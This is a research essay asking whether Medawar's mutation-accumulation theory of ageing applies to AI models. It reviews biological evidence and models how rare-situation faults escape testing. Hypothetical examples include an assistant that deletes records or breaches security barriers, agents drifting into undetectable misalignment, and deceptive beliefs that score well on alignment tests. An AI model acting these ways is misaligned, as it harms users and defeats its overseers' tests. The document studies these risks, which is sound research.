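# Whether AI dispositions are situation-specific enough for mutation-accumulation logic to apply

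## What Medawar's theory requires, and what it would mean for an AI model

Mutation accumulation, one of the main theories of why organisms age, holds that harmful mutations build up in a species if they take effect at ages when natural selection is too weak to remove them. The British zoologist Peter Medawar proposed it in a 1951 lecture, *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, published the next year. R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane had already seen that selection acts more strongly on the young than on the old. *Horizons in the evolution of aging* recounts how George Williams later developed the idea and William Hamilton gave it a mathematical form.

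Medawar's reasoning applies beyond aging to any variant (a heritable difference) that does harm only where selection hardly acts. An AI model might carry variants like that. Suppose a model has a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation) that does damage in a situation people almost never put it in, and that doesn't affect its behavior elsewhere. Its developers would have no occasion to notice the fault, and later versions could inherit it. Whether this can happen depends largely on whether a model's dispositions are separate enough for one to go bad without changing the others.

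### The argument from test-tubes

Medawar began with an example of objects that do not age. A laboratory has 1,000 test-tubes, none of which grows more fragile with time. Accidents break 10% of them every month, and a steward replaces the losses. After some years the stock stabilizes at 100 tubes in their first month, 90 in their second, 81 in their third and so on. Old tubes are scarce only because they have had more chances to break.

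If the tubes reproduce at 10% a month whatever their age, an old tube can expect as many future offspring as a young one. But old tubes as a group contribute little to the next generation because there are so few of them.

A hereditary defect that made a tube fall to pieces at a set age would be equally fatal to the tube at any age, but its effect on the population would depend on when it struck. If it struck at one month, the population would collapse. At one year, the damage would be real but bearable, because only about a quarter of tubes last that long, and by then they have produced most of the offspring they ever will. At five years it would hardly matter, since fewer than one tube in 500 survives to that age.

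Mutation keeps introducing harmful variants. Selection is too weak to stop those that act late enough from spreading, and ageing is the sum of their effects in the few individuals that live long enough to show them. Medawar called senility an artefact of domestication that appears when people shelter animals from the accidents that would normally kill them. He overstated this. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (Austad and Hoffman, 2018) cites dozens of field studies that have since found ageing in wild animals. These findings don't undermine his argument, which requires only that selection weaken with age.

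In Medawar's theory, a late-acting harmful gene escapes selection because the occasions on which its effects show are rare. A popular version says instead that such genes escape because they act after reproduction has ended. Medawar rejected this because the end of reproduction is itself part of ageing and so cannot explain it, and the test-tubes in his example stay fertile for as long as they last. His point about rarity carries over to AI models, which have no reproductive age but do have rare situations.

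Lehtonen (2020), in *Longevity and the drift barrier*, turned the test-tube story into a formula. Take a population that does not age, with an adult death rate μ and an age at first reproduction b. A mutation that kills its bearer at a later age x has a selective disadvantage of

e^(−μ(x − b)),

which is just the chance that a newly mature adult is still alive at x. In a finite population, luck also moves variants up and down in frequency; biologists call this drift. A harmful variant can spread by drift once its disadvantage falls below roughly 1/N, where N is the effective population size. Setting the two equal gives the age beyond which selection cannot keep out even a lethal mutation:

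x = b + ln(N)/μ.

With Medawar's numbers (N about 1,000, μ about 0.1 a month, b zero), the limit falls between five and six years. A stock ten times larger would extend it by only about two years.

### Huntington's disease, and why it is an awkward example

The usual illustration is Huntington's disease, a fatal nervous disorder caused by an overlong stretch of repeated DNA in a single gene. The mutation is dominant, so one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease. A dominant mutation that killed in childhood would vanish with its first bearer. Huntington's may persist because it usually begins later, when many carriers have already had their children. *The clinical phenotype of carriers of intermediate alleles in the huntingtin gene* gives an average onset between 30 and 50. *The hyperfunction theory* accordingly lists the disease as a suggested example of mutation accumulation.

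Medawar used the disease to make a slightly different point. He assumed that the age of onset is heritable too. Carriers who fall ill later will on average leave more children, so selection should push the onset later and later, but more weakly as it nears the end of the reproductive years. Men can have children for longer than women, and the disease begins later in men, which he took as indirect evidence. He saw postponing a harmful effect until hardly anyone lives to feel it as equivalent to eliminating it.

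It is less clear that the gene does nothing before the illness begins. A review by Garcia Ruiz (2025), *Movement disorders*, describes a long-running study of people under 20 at risk of the disease, in which carriers had better cognitive, behavioural and motor scores than non-carriers before a long decline. Morton, Skillings and colleagues (2019), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy in mice carrying a CAG repeat expansion*, bred mice with a repeat of the length that causes adult disease in humans. These mice lived longer than their normal littermates, and the males kept breeding for longer, though the survival comparison included only 15 normal mice. Evidence on human fertility conflicts. *Antagonistic pleiotropy as a widespread mechanism* cites a Canadian comparison in which patients had 39% more children than their unaffected siblings, while *RNAi mechanisms in Huntington's disease therapy* states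 that there is no evidence of extra children. If the early benefit is real, this textbook case of a gene that is harmless until late in life instead supports a rival theory, in which a gene helps early in life and harms later.

### Three conditions

Medawar's argument needs three things to hold together:

1. There must be variants with confined effects, that is, effects which appear only at certain ages or in certain situations and are neutral elsewhere.
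2. Selection must be weak at the ages or in the situations where those effects appear.
3. New variants of this kind must keep arising.

The supply of new mutations is the easiest requirement to document. Even Huntington's disease keeps arising from new mutations. *Incidence of Huntington disease in a northeastern Spanish region* records a father with 33 repeats, short of the range that reliably causes the disease, who passed a fully disease-causing version of the gene to his son. It puts the minimum rate of new mutation in that population at 2.0%. The requirement for weak selection may be strict. Dańko, Kozłowski and colleagues (2012) simulated competing genotypes in *Mutation Accumulation May Be a Minor Force in Shaping Life History Traits* and found that mutations accumulated only at ages with a negligible effect on fitness.

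Medawar knew that the difficult requirement is that a gene's effects be confined to particular ages. In a footnote he warned that what geneticists label a "coat colour" gene may do many other things, some of them more important than colouring the coat. He proposed to define a gene's time of action as the age at which swapping one version of the gene for another changes some stated character. This definition is useful because an experimenter can check whether an effect is confined by swapping the variant and looking for a difference at every age.

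Another difficulty is how a mutation's effects could be confined to a particular age. *Senescence evolution under the catastrophic accumulation of deleterious mutations* points out that these effects cannot depend strictly on time, so they must depend on a cue in the body that changes with time, such as hormone levels or accumulated damage. The classical models mostly assumed that age-confined effects exist, and the experimental evidence for them is mixed, according to *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves*.

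### Three patterns of effect

A variant that does harm in rare cases can have one of three effects in common cases, and each corresponds to a different theory of ageing. Brengdahl, Kimber and colleagues (2020) compare the three in *Deleterious mutations show increasing negative effects with age in Drosophila melanogaster*.

If the variant has no effect in the common case, mutation accumulation in Medawar's original sense applies. Selection barely acts on the variant, and chance mostly determines whether it spreads or disappears.

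A variant that is harmful in both common and rare situations, but worse in the rare ones, shows what biologists call positive pleiotropy, meaning that its effects have the same sign at several ages or in several situations. Mutation accumulation in its original form does not predict this pattern, although the geneticist Brian Charlesworth later widened the theory to include mutations that act across many ages. Brengdahl and colleagues treat harm that grows with age as a separate route to ageing. Selection can act on such variants through their early harm, so each one stays much rarer than a variant whose harm is confined to late life. Brengdahl and colleagues suggest that these variants could still cause ageing if most harmful mutations are of this type and many new ones arise in total.

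If the variant helps in the common case and harms in the rare one, selection promotes it. This is antagonistic pleiotropy, the theory Williams published in 1957. Medawar had already worked out the arithmetic. He compared a population of test-tubes that never burst and had a birth-rate of 10% a month with one that had a birth-rate of 11% but whose tubes all burst at the age of two years. The mortal population still outgrew the other by a small margin, with about 1.01 offspring per tube over a lifetime against 1.00.

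Austad and Hoffman describe one way to tell the theories apart. Mutations occur at random, so if ageing came mainly from accumulated mutations, each lineage should have its own set of faults, whereas under antagonistic pleiotropy the same few trade-offs should recur across species.

### What varies, what passes on and what selects in AI models

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Training sets the weights. In the first and longest stage, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next word more likely. Fine-tuning follows, with further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which may be answers to imitate or the model's own attempts with scores attached. Fine-tuning strongly shapes most of what users experience as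 the model's manner, such as its helpfulness or its refusals.

Inheritance takes several forms. Every running copy of a model has the same weights, so copying is exact. A fine-tuned version starts from its parent's weights and changes some of them. A new generation often starts from random weights, but it may learn from much of the same data, under similar methods, and from text and scores that earlier models produced. A fault can pass easily from a model to its fine-tuned descendants, but it can reach a model trained from random weights only through the data or the methods, unless it arises again.

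Selection happens at more than one level. During training, each update to the weights strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. Developers then test candidate versions, discard or retrain those that do badly, and carry forward the data and methods that produced the good ones. Customers add further selection by choosing which models to use. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, says that natural selection occurs wherever there is enough variation, successors tend to resemble their predecessors, and variants propagate at different rates. He argues that AI development fits this description. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine how much natural selection can explain about advanced AI. That debate is about what strong selection would favour, such as drives towards self-preservation, whereas Medawar's logic is about what builds up where selection is missing.

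In AI models, new variants seem certain to keep arising, since every round of training changes behaviour in ways nobody intended. Selection is also plausibly weak in rare situations. A situation that arises once in a million conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 ordinary ones. Training doesn't help there either, because the adjustments that make it much more efficient than blind mutation respond only to examples the model encounters.

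Two differences from biology, however, may make selection against a model's rare failures stronger than their frequency suggests. First, developers can stage rare situations, much as Medawar's steward could learn about late disintegration by keeping a few tubes in a padded box, though they can stage only what someone has thought of. Second, when an old mouse dies of a late-acting gene, selection removes only that mouse, but if someone notices a bad failure in one copy of a model and traces its cause, the developer can correct or withdraw every copy at once.

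The remaining requirement is that effects be confined, which can be illustrated with an office assistant built on a language model. A confined fault would be a habit of deleting records only when the assistant has sole control of the backups, with no effect on its other work. With positive pleiotropy, the assistant would be generally careless about permission, overstepping in small ways every week and disastrously when it controlled something important. Ordinary testing would have a fair chance of exposing this carelessness. With antagonistic pleiotropy, the trait might be persistence, which helps the assistant finish tasks and earn good ratings on most days but does harm when the only way to finish is to break through a security barrier. Testing on common situations would strengthen this persistence. So even if confined faults turned out to be rare in AI models, harmful rare behaviour could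 still spread through antagonistic pleiotropy, the mechanism Williams proposed.

Coupling is the share of a variant's harm in rare situations that also appears in common ones. It ranges from 0, when the harm is confined to rare situations, to 1, when it is equally great in both. This matters for Medawar's theory because common situations are so much more numerous that even slight coupling may let selection act on the variant.

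### Near relatives in the AI literature

A brief web search found no published work that applies Medawar's condition to AI models, though a fuller search might. The closest work it found is *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal. Misalignment here means goals or conduct at odds with what the developers intend. They hypothesize that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment at each step, provided their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable.

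Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of drifting and a detectability of 1 or 0. At every step, some aligned agents become misaligned, the detectable ones are eliminated, and new aligned agents replace them, with traits drawn from the existing population. Undetectable misalignment built up slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, because fast drifters kept being eliminated. When the population started with fewer slow drifters, far more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift levelled off. Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents. The misbehaviour observed so far looks to them more like characters learned from text, or habits that training rewarded, than like goals the models came to by accident.

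In both this simulation and Medawar's theory, faults survive because no test removes them. But in the simulation, detectability is a fixed property of the agent and does not depend on how often a situation comes up. An undetectable agent is misaligned throughout, and its misalignment is hidden. Medawar's kind of fault would occur in an agent that behaves well in nearly every situation and conceals nothing.

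In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each belief in a population of models two values, one for its score on an alignment test and one for its actual impact. The paper studies how repeated testing can establish deceptive beliefs. A harmful belief that scores well is closer to Williams's pattern than to Medawar's, because the test actively favours it.

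### Separate habits or one character

There are two opposed expectations about whether effects in models are confined to particular situations. One is that a model is a large collection of separate habits, each learned from examples of a particular kind of situation and triggered by its cues. The model's conduct towards a customer asking for a refund would then reveal very little about its conduct when running a power station. Coupling between situations would be near 0, ordinary tests would not lead to the removal of faults that appear only in rare situations, and Medawar's logic would apply.

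The other expectation is that training produces something more like a character. Honesty in small matters and in large ones would come from the same underlying tendency, so if one got worse, the other would too. With coupling this high, developers who selected on everyday conduct would also be selecting on conduct in rare situations without knowing it, and faults of Medawar's kind could not build up.

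There is a theoretical reason to lean towards the second view. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, and draws on a statistical theory which predicts that learning will sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate solution over a more complicated, accurate one. One general tendency is simpler than a thousand separate rules with exceptions, so a preference for simplicity should favour a shared character. I don't find this very reassuring, and neither does the paper, which warns that many training datasets may lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions.

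If the answer that pleases the user is also the one that helps them in nearly all of a model's training, training could produce whichever tendency is simpler, pleasing or helping. The difference would show only in the few situations where the two answers differ.

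## How far harmful mutations are confined to late life or rare conditions

Brengdahl and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a mutation could cause harm only in old age. They argue that most genes are active throughout life and change little in activity during adulthood, so a fault in one should usually show early. They also studied single mutations directly by breeding them into fruit flies and counting the flies' eggs at three ages.

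### Twenty mutations in fruit flies

The team chose 20 mutations that visibly change a fly's body even in a single copy. They crossed each one into a large, genetically varied laboratory population for at least eleven generations, until carriers and normal flies had much the same genes apart from the mutation. For each mutation, they compared 500 to 550 female carriers with as many normal females from the same parents, housed in the same vials. They counted eggs on days 5, 19 and 33 of adult life. Most flies live to day 33, which is moderately old for a fly.

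Fifteen of the mutations reduced egg-laying on day 5, and a sixteenth proved harmful once the team included the later counts. The other four had no detectable harmful effect. The harm grew with age for 14 of the 16 harmful mutations, and for ten of those it grew significantly faster between days 19 and 33 than between days 5 and 19.

The mutations that did the most damage early also tended to do the most damage late. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Among the 16 harmful mutations, it was 0.62 between days 5 and 33, which means that in about four in five pairs, the mutation that was worse on day 5 was also worse on day 33. Between days 19 and 33 it was 0.80. Medawar's original theory predicts no such link between ages.

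Brengdahl and colleagues suggest that the harm may grow with age because a faulty gene lets toxic by-products build up, uses up the body's spare capacity, or leaves fewer resources for repair. Alternatively, the mutation's effect may stay the same while an ageing body copes with it less well. In that case something else must have started the ageing, possibly mutations of the kind Medawar described.

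All 20 mutations had fairly large effects, and natural populations would quickly lose mutations this harmful. Brengdahl and colleagues accept this but see no reason why the size of an effect should change its pattern across ages. The way they chose the mutations seems a more serious limitation. They needed to recognize carriers by eye, so they could hardly have picked a mutation that did nothing until old age, since it would be invisible in a young fly. The experiment is good evidence that mutations whose harm grows with age exist and may be common, but it cannot show how rare mutations with no early effect are.

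### Spontaneous mutations and the death of frail flies

Other experimenters have studied mutations that nobody selected. They keep separate lines of flies in conditions where selection can remove few new mutations, let mutations build up over generations, and then compare the lines. Brengdahl and colleagues review the main results, which differ from their own. Pletcher and colleagues found that death rates varied more among lines early in life than late. Yampolsky and colleagues measured mortality in a different set of lines, and Mack and colleagues measured egg-laying. Both groups also found larger effects in young flies, at least in the early generations of their experiments.

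The favoured explanation is that the frailest flies die first. Suppose a line's mutations make half of its flies frail, and most of the frail ones die within three weeks. An experimenter who measures the line in its fifth week will measure mainly robust flies, so the mutations will seem to have lost their effect. Pletcher and colleagues used inbred flies, and inbreeding makes flies more sensitive to small differences in their surroundings. In the other two studies, flies within a line carried different numbers of mutations, so those with the most may have died early. Brengdahl and colleagues largely avoided the problem by stopping while most flies were still alive. The dispute is still open, because one theoretical model also predicts that new mutations will do more harm early in life.

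These researchers disagree about whether the harm from mutations grows or shrinks with age, but they all found plenty of it in young flies. Whichever side is right, that counts against the harm being confined to late life. But each fly line carries many mutations, so a few that act only late in life could go unnoticed.

### Mutations that act at many ages

Charlesworth's 2001 model extends the theory by letting a mutation act across several or all adult ages, where earlier versions assumed it acted only within a short span. Selection responds to the harm at every age, but early harm counts for more. Mutations that do most of their harm late in life can therefore still accumulate, and performance at different ages can be positively correlated, as experiments often find.

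This wider theory is harder to distinguish from its rivals. Mutation accumulation predicts that genetic differences in fitness should widen with age and that inbreeding should do more damage in older animals. Many studies have confirmed both predictions. But Brengdahl and colleagues point out that mutations whose harm grows with age would produce the same results, provided they are partly recessive (a single copy does less than half the harm of two) and differ more in their effects as the animal ages. So this evidence, which biologists have long counted in favour of mutation accumulation, does not establish that any mutation has no effect in youth.

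Very precise confinement also poses a theoretical problem. In Medawar's test-tube example, selection cannot keep out a mutation that kills after about 69 months. That calculation considers only one mutation, and *Senescence evolution under the catastrophic accumulation of deleterious mutations* works out what happens after it spreads to the whole population. No tube then lives past 69 months, so a tube that breaks at 62 months loses only seven months of possible life, which is too little for selection to act on. With Medawar's numbers, the paper's formula lowers the limit to 62 months, then to 58, and so on until every tube breaks as soon as it matures.

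Aubier and Galipaud regard this outcome as unrealistic. They found that the slide can stop if harm can strike only at certain ages, perhaps because it depends on some change in the body. Suppose the tubes could break only on their birthdays. A mutation that kills at six years could spread, and the limit would fall to between 63 and 64 months. The next possible age of death is five years, or 60 months, which is too early for a mutation to spread, so the process would end. On this model, a species would be in far more trouble if its mutations could be timed precisely than if they could act only at certain ages.

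### The early cases of a late disease

Inherited mutations in the human gene BRCA1 greatly raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The average age of onset is about 55, after menopause, and geneticists had generally assumed that selection does not act on these mutations. Pavard and Metcalf (2007) tested this assumption by calculation in *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics*. They took the risk of cancer at each age from a combined analysis of 22 studies and added it to the death rates of three populations: French Canadians of the 17th and 18th centuries, the Ache hunter-gatherers of the Amazonian forests, and a hypothetical population in extremely harsh conditions. They assumed that every cancer was fatal without modern medicine.

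| Population | Cancers before age 45 | Selective disadvantage of carriers | Effective population size above which selection outweighs drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Quebec | 27% | 5.4% | 92 |
| Ache | 24% | 8.3% | 60 |
| Hypothetical | 15% | 3.8% | 130 |

Human populations rarely have an effective size below 100, so selection has probably acted against these variants for most of human history. The age of onset varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 years, so enough women fall ill while they can still have children for selection to act. Pavard and Metcalf found that if onset varied as widely around an average of 70, selection would still outweigh drift in a population with an effective size of 1,000. A disease would escape selection only if it started late on average and at nearly the same age in everyone.

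The result fits what geneticists know about BRCA1. Most of its harmful variants are recent and rare, as expected if selection keeps removing them. If about one woman in 1,000 carries such a variant, new mutations must replace the losses at a rate of about 5 per 100,000 births, which is normal for a gene. A few variants are old and common, including one found in more than 1% of Ashkenazi Jewish women, probably because a small group of founders happened to carry it. The main uncertainty is that the cancer risk estimates come from modern women. If women in the past had a lower risk, because of differences in diet or childbearing, selection against the variants was weaker than the table suggests.

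Pavard and Metcalf conclude that mutation accumulation probably contributes less to mortality in old age than biologists had thought, but their result also removes an objection to the theory. Critics had argued that if selection stops at menopause, harmful mutations should accumulate just after it and no woman should live much longer. Because the age of onset varies, even late-acting mutations face some selection, which prevents this "wall of death".

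A fault in an AI model could have early cases too. It might usually need a rare situation to appear but occasionally appear in an ordinary one, and those few appearances could be enough for a developer to catch it.

### Genes that are more active in old age

Individual mutations are hard to study in large numbers, so some researchers look at whole sets of genes. Where selection removes harmful mutations efficiently, few changes that alter a gene's protein survive, and the gene stays much the same across species. In *Under the Shadow*, Yıldız, İzgi and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to compare genes that become more active as adult animals age with genes that become less active. In the brains of chickens and fruit flies, and in the liver and skin of killifish, the genes that were more active in old age had changed more over evolutionary time, which suggests that selection on them has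 been weaker.

An earlier analysis of humans, macaques, mice and rats had found the same pattern in 76% of 66 datasets. But old tissue contains a different mix of cells from young tissue, which might explain the result. Immune cells, for instance, rely on genes that are poorly conserved at any age, so if old tissue has more of them, the pattern would appear even if no cell changed its behaviour. Yıldız and colleagues therefore looked within single types of mouse cell. In each of the six organs they examined, the pattern held for most cell types.

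In one ant species whose queens do not seem to become less fertile with age, another group found that genes more active in old age were better conserved, the reverse of the usual pattern. Medawar's theory would predict this, because selection still acts on old queens. Naked mole-rats, whose risk of dying does not appear to rise with age, should show the same reversal. They showed the usual pattern instead, but the data came from only two animals.

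These studies suggest that a gene can come under weaker selection merely because more of its activity falls late in life. They do not show that any mutation does harm only in old age. A gene that is more active in old animals is usually active in young ones too, and the method assumes that such genes carry variants that do their harm late.

### Genes used only in some conditions

Uncommon conditions, as well as old age, can make a gene's effects rare. The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells while it has food. When food runs out, the cells gather into a slug, which turns into a stalk topped with spores. Many generations of solitary life pass between these social stages, so selection seldom acts on genes used only in the social stage.

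de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, compared the genomes of 67 strains. They identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their activity in the social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did, and more of them were broken. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cuts the protein short, whereas random sets of genes of the same size would usually contain between 46 and 72 such cases.

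De Oliveira and colleagues think the social genes vary more because long periods of disuse dilute selection on them. Another possible explanation is that cells in a slug compete to become spores and avoid dying in the stalk, and this conflict might favour a constant supply of new variants. But the researchers also found extra variation in changes that leave the protein unaltered, which competition between cells would not be expected to favour. They found it too in genes that were inactive in both the solitary and the social stages they sampled, and which presumably work in some other condition. The social genes were not simply unimportant either, because the extra variation remained when the researchers looked only at those that related species had conserved.

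Selection on these genes was weaker but had not disappeared. Protein-altering changes were still less common than they would be without selection. If a population uses a gene in one generation out of a hundred, a harmful mutation in it reduces fitness on average by about a hundredth as much as it would if every generation used the gene. In a large enough population, selection can still act on an effect that small.

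In the horned beetle *Onthophagus taurus*, well-fed male larvae grow into large adults with long horns, and poorly fed ones become small and almost hornless. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* (Valena and Moczek, 2012) reports that genes more active in one form than the other have evolved faster than genes both forms use equally. Diluted selection would produce this pattern, but the fast evolution may have come first. In some insects and amphibians, genes of this kind evolve quickly even in related species that have only one form. Perhaps selection on these genes was already weak before they took on a role in building the alternative forms.

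The beetles also show that it is hard to predict where a gene's failure will do harm from where the gene is active. The gene *dachshund* is active in growing horns, but when researchers silenced it, the horns developed normally and other parts of the body did not. Silencing *FoxO* changed the beetles' growth and genitals as well as the horns of large males. By contrast, silencing the male version of *doublesex* greatly reduced the horns of large males and left small males unaffected. Some effects are therefore limited to one condition, but Valena and Moczek's examples suggest that the only way to find out is to disable the gene and check for differences throughout the body and across conditions.

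### Abilities that bacteria no longer use

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* has grown 12 populations on glucose since 1988. Every day researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply again. The ability to live on other foods has become useless to them, or nearly so. They could lose it through mutation accumulation, if the mutations responsible don't affect growth on glucose, or through a trade-off, if those mutations improve growth on glucose.

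Cooper and Lenski at first found evidence for trade-offs. After 20,000 generations on glucose, the bacteria respired less on many other foods. The losses were similar across populations and had come early, when the bacteria were improving fastest on glucose. Some populations had also acquired faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. If mutation accumulation were responsible, these "mutators" should have lost much more than the rest, but they had not.

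Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test. It indicated that the bacteria had become worse at using glucose, the one food on which they had certainly improved, so they measured growth instead and got very different results. At 20,000 generations, growth on other foods had improved in 165 cases and declined in 99. By 50,000 generations there were 119 improvements and 167 declines, but the declines were concentrated in the mutators. Five of the seven mutator strains grew more slowly, or not at all, on almost every alternative food. Strains with normal mutation rates still had more improvements (80) than declines (52).

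Leiby and Marx also grew the bacteria at 30°C instead of their usual 37°C. Many mutations make proteins slightly unstable, and cooler conditions can compensate for this. Cooling restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator strain had completely lost the ability to grow on a food, and in 6 of 23 such cases for the other strains. This is consistent with many small faults building up in proteins that the bacteria no longer needed.

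Given the later study, mutation accumulation is the better explanation for most of the decline, though trade-offs played some part, as when all 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on. Leiby and Marx say that only testing the mutations one at a time could settle the matter. *The problem of mediocre generalists* describes another experiment, by Remold and colleagues, suggesting that the balance between the two causes may depend on the environment.

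Strains with normal mutation rates went 50,000 generations without being fed these foods and on the whole got better at using them. *The Origins of Specialization* gives one possible reason. A cell living on glucose has to build all its own components, and some of the chemical pathways it uses to do so share steps with the pathways that break down other foods. Selection on the pathways that build components can therefore preserve the ones that break down other foods. Another reason may be that the foods were not entirely absent, because living cells leak acetate and dead ones release their contents.

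Leiby and Marx used a computer model of the cell's metabolism to test whether the abilities to use foods more similar to glucose were better protected, and found no significant relationship. Shared machinery may well have protected some unused abilities, but similarity to glucose did not predict which ones. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that an AI model's good conduct in common situations will protect its conduct in similar rare ones.

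### Postponing the harm

Medawar thought that a mutation's harm need not start out confined to late life, because selection could postpone it, as in his account of Huntington's disease. In *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* he adds that postponement may sometimes be the only way to eliminate a harmful gene. He did not explain why, telling his audience that the argument would need pleiotropy and linkage (the tendency of neighbouring genes to be inherited together) and that he had no time to cover them.

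He probably had something like this in mind. A harmful gene may also do something useful, or sit next to a gene that does. Selection cannot then remove it without losing the benefit, but it can favour other genes that delay the harm. Medawar defined a gene's time of action relative to "a stated genetic and environmental context", so a change in other genes can shift the age at which the harm appears.

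If this is right, a mutation that was at first harmful at every age could become harmful only in late life, because selection removed only the early harm. Similarly, developers who train a fault out of an AI model in every situation they test might leave it intact in situations they don't test.

Mutations that have no effect outside one age or condition may exist, but nobody has shown that they are common. Biologists more often find mutations whose harm is concentrated late in life or in rare conditions but that have some effect elsewhere. These mutations can still persist, and may contribute to ageing, if selection against them is weak enough or new ones arise often enough. A faint trace of a fault in a model's everyday behaviour would therefore rule out Medawar's logic only if selection were strong enough to act on it.

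## How much coupling is enough to stop accumulation

Selection can act against a fault only if the fault has a strong enough effect on everyday behavior, and how strong depends on how rare the fault's main situation is. A small model illustrates this relationship, but its numbers are not estimates for any real AI system.

### A model with one rare situation

Suppose a rare situation makes up a share f of all cases. A variant does harm b in each rare case and c times b in each common case, where c is the coupling. Selection against the variant equals its average harm over all cases:

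s = b[(1 − f)c + f].

In each round of training and testing, versions with the variant leave a fraction s fewer successors than versions without it. The f in the brackets stands for dilution by disuse, as in the amoeba's social genes. Van Dyken and Wade (2010) modelled this effect in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*.

New variants of this kind arise at a rate u per round. Their frequency settles at about u/s, where arrivals balance removals, but only while s is much larger than u. If s falls below u, they spread to practically every version.

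Take a situation that comes up once in 10,000 cases (f = 0.0001), with b = 1 and u = 0.00001:

| Coupling c | Selection s | Versions that carry the variant | Share of its harm that falls in common cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.9% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.1% | 99% |

If a situation comes up in about one case in 10,000, a fault that does one ten-thousandth as much harm in a common case as in the rare one faces twice the selection it would face if it did no harm in common cases. This halves its frequency. A coupling of 1% cuts the frequency a hundredfold. If the situation came up in one case out of ten, the same 1% would lower the frequency by only about 8%. The effect of a coupling therefore depends on its size relative to f, the share of cases in which the situation comes up, so the rarer the situation, the weaker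 the coupling that can stop accumulation.

Weak coupling does not always keep a fault rare. If variants arose a hundred times as often (u = 0.001), a coupling of 1% would leave about 10% of versions with the fault, though with no coupling all of them would eventually have it.

The balance takes roughly 1/s rounds to develop. With no coupling that is 10,000 rounds, far more than any developer will run. If no versions carry the variant at the start, after 100 rounds it would have reached 0.1% of versions with no coupling and 0.06% with a coupling of 1%. So coupling makes little difference early on unless selection is much stronger than in this example. It may well be much stronger in AI training, since a developer who finds a serious fault can discard the version.

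### Carriers of recessive diseases

Human recessive diseases show how a weak link can strengthen selection. A person with two faulty copies of the gene has the disease, while a carrier with one faulty copy seems healthy. If one copy in 1,000 is faulty, about one person in 500 is a carrier and one in a million has the disease. Carriers outnumber patients by about 2,000 to one, so if being a carrier reduced fitness by only 1/2,000 as much as having the disease, selection against faulty copies would double.

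Judd, Spence and colleagues (2026), in *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*, examined 796 genes that medical databases list as purely recessive, using genetic data from 705,148 people. If faulty copies harmed only people who had two of them, their frequency could not settle below the square root of the gene's mutation rate, even for a disease that always kills. The square root appears because the rare condition, having two faulty copies, becomes more common as those copies spread, whereas f in the model above is fixed. For nearly all the genes, the observed frequency was far below this minimum.

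Inbreeding could push the frequency down by producing more people with two faulty copies, but every couple in the population would have to be first cousins to explain 95% of the genes. Harmful variants that the researchers failed to count could also explain a shortfall, but their correction for these would have to be about 104 times larger for even half the genes to fit.

Judd and colleagues conclude that most of the selection acts through slight harm to carriers. Even if they assume that having two faulty copies is always fatal, 73% of the genes have at least 90% of their selection acting through carriers. Only 9% of the genes fit the textbook picture.

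Direct evidence of harm to carriers is weaker. The team tested carriers for effects on 161 measurable traits, such as body weight, and found at least one effect for 18% of the genes, about the same share as for genes not on the recessive list. They suspect that most of the effects are too small to detect in current samples or involve traits nobody measured. If so, natural selection has been removing these faults because of harm too slight for doctors to notice.

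### Small changes in behaviour may cost very little

In the model above, c is a share of harm. A developer would more easily observe a change in behaviour, which may not shrink at the same rate as c.

Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, modelled an organism that always expresses one form and expresses another only under some conditions. The two forms share underlying traits to varying degrees. Near a trait's best value, harm grows with the square of the distance from it, so a mutation that shifts the everyday form one-hundredth as far as the rare form does only about one ten-thousandth as much harm to the everyday form. If faults in AI models behaved the same way, a fault that shifted everyday behaviour 1% as far as rare behaviour would have a coupling of 0.0001, which only halves the fault's frequency in the worked example.

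Wang and DuBose simulated 50 generations in which the organism never expressed the rare form. The rare form's quality fell quickly when the two forms shared no traits, but even a little sharing slowed the decline considerably. Sharing matters most in their formula when the organism seldom expresses the rare form, which agrees with the comparison between c and f.

The decline was faster when the degree of sharing could also mutate. A link between everyday and rare behavior that protects a model now might therefore weaken over later rounds of training, particularly if developers keep correcting the everyday signs of a fault without fixing its cause.

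### What tests can detect

Natural selection acts on every lost offspring, whatever the cause, but a developer who selects by testing can act only on faults that appear in the tests. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 common cases, the chance that it appears in none of n tests is 0.999^n, which is 37% for 1,000 tests and 5% for 3,000. In general, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is about three divided by its rate.

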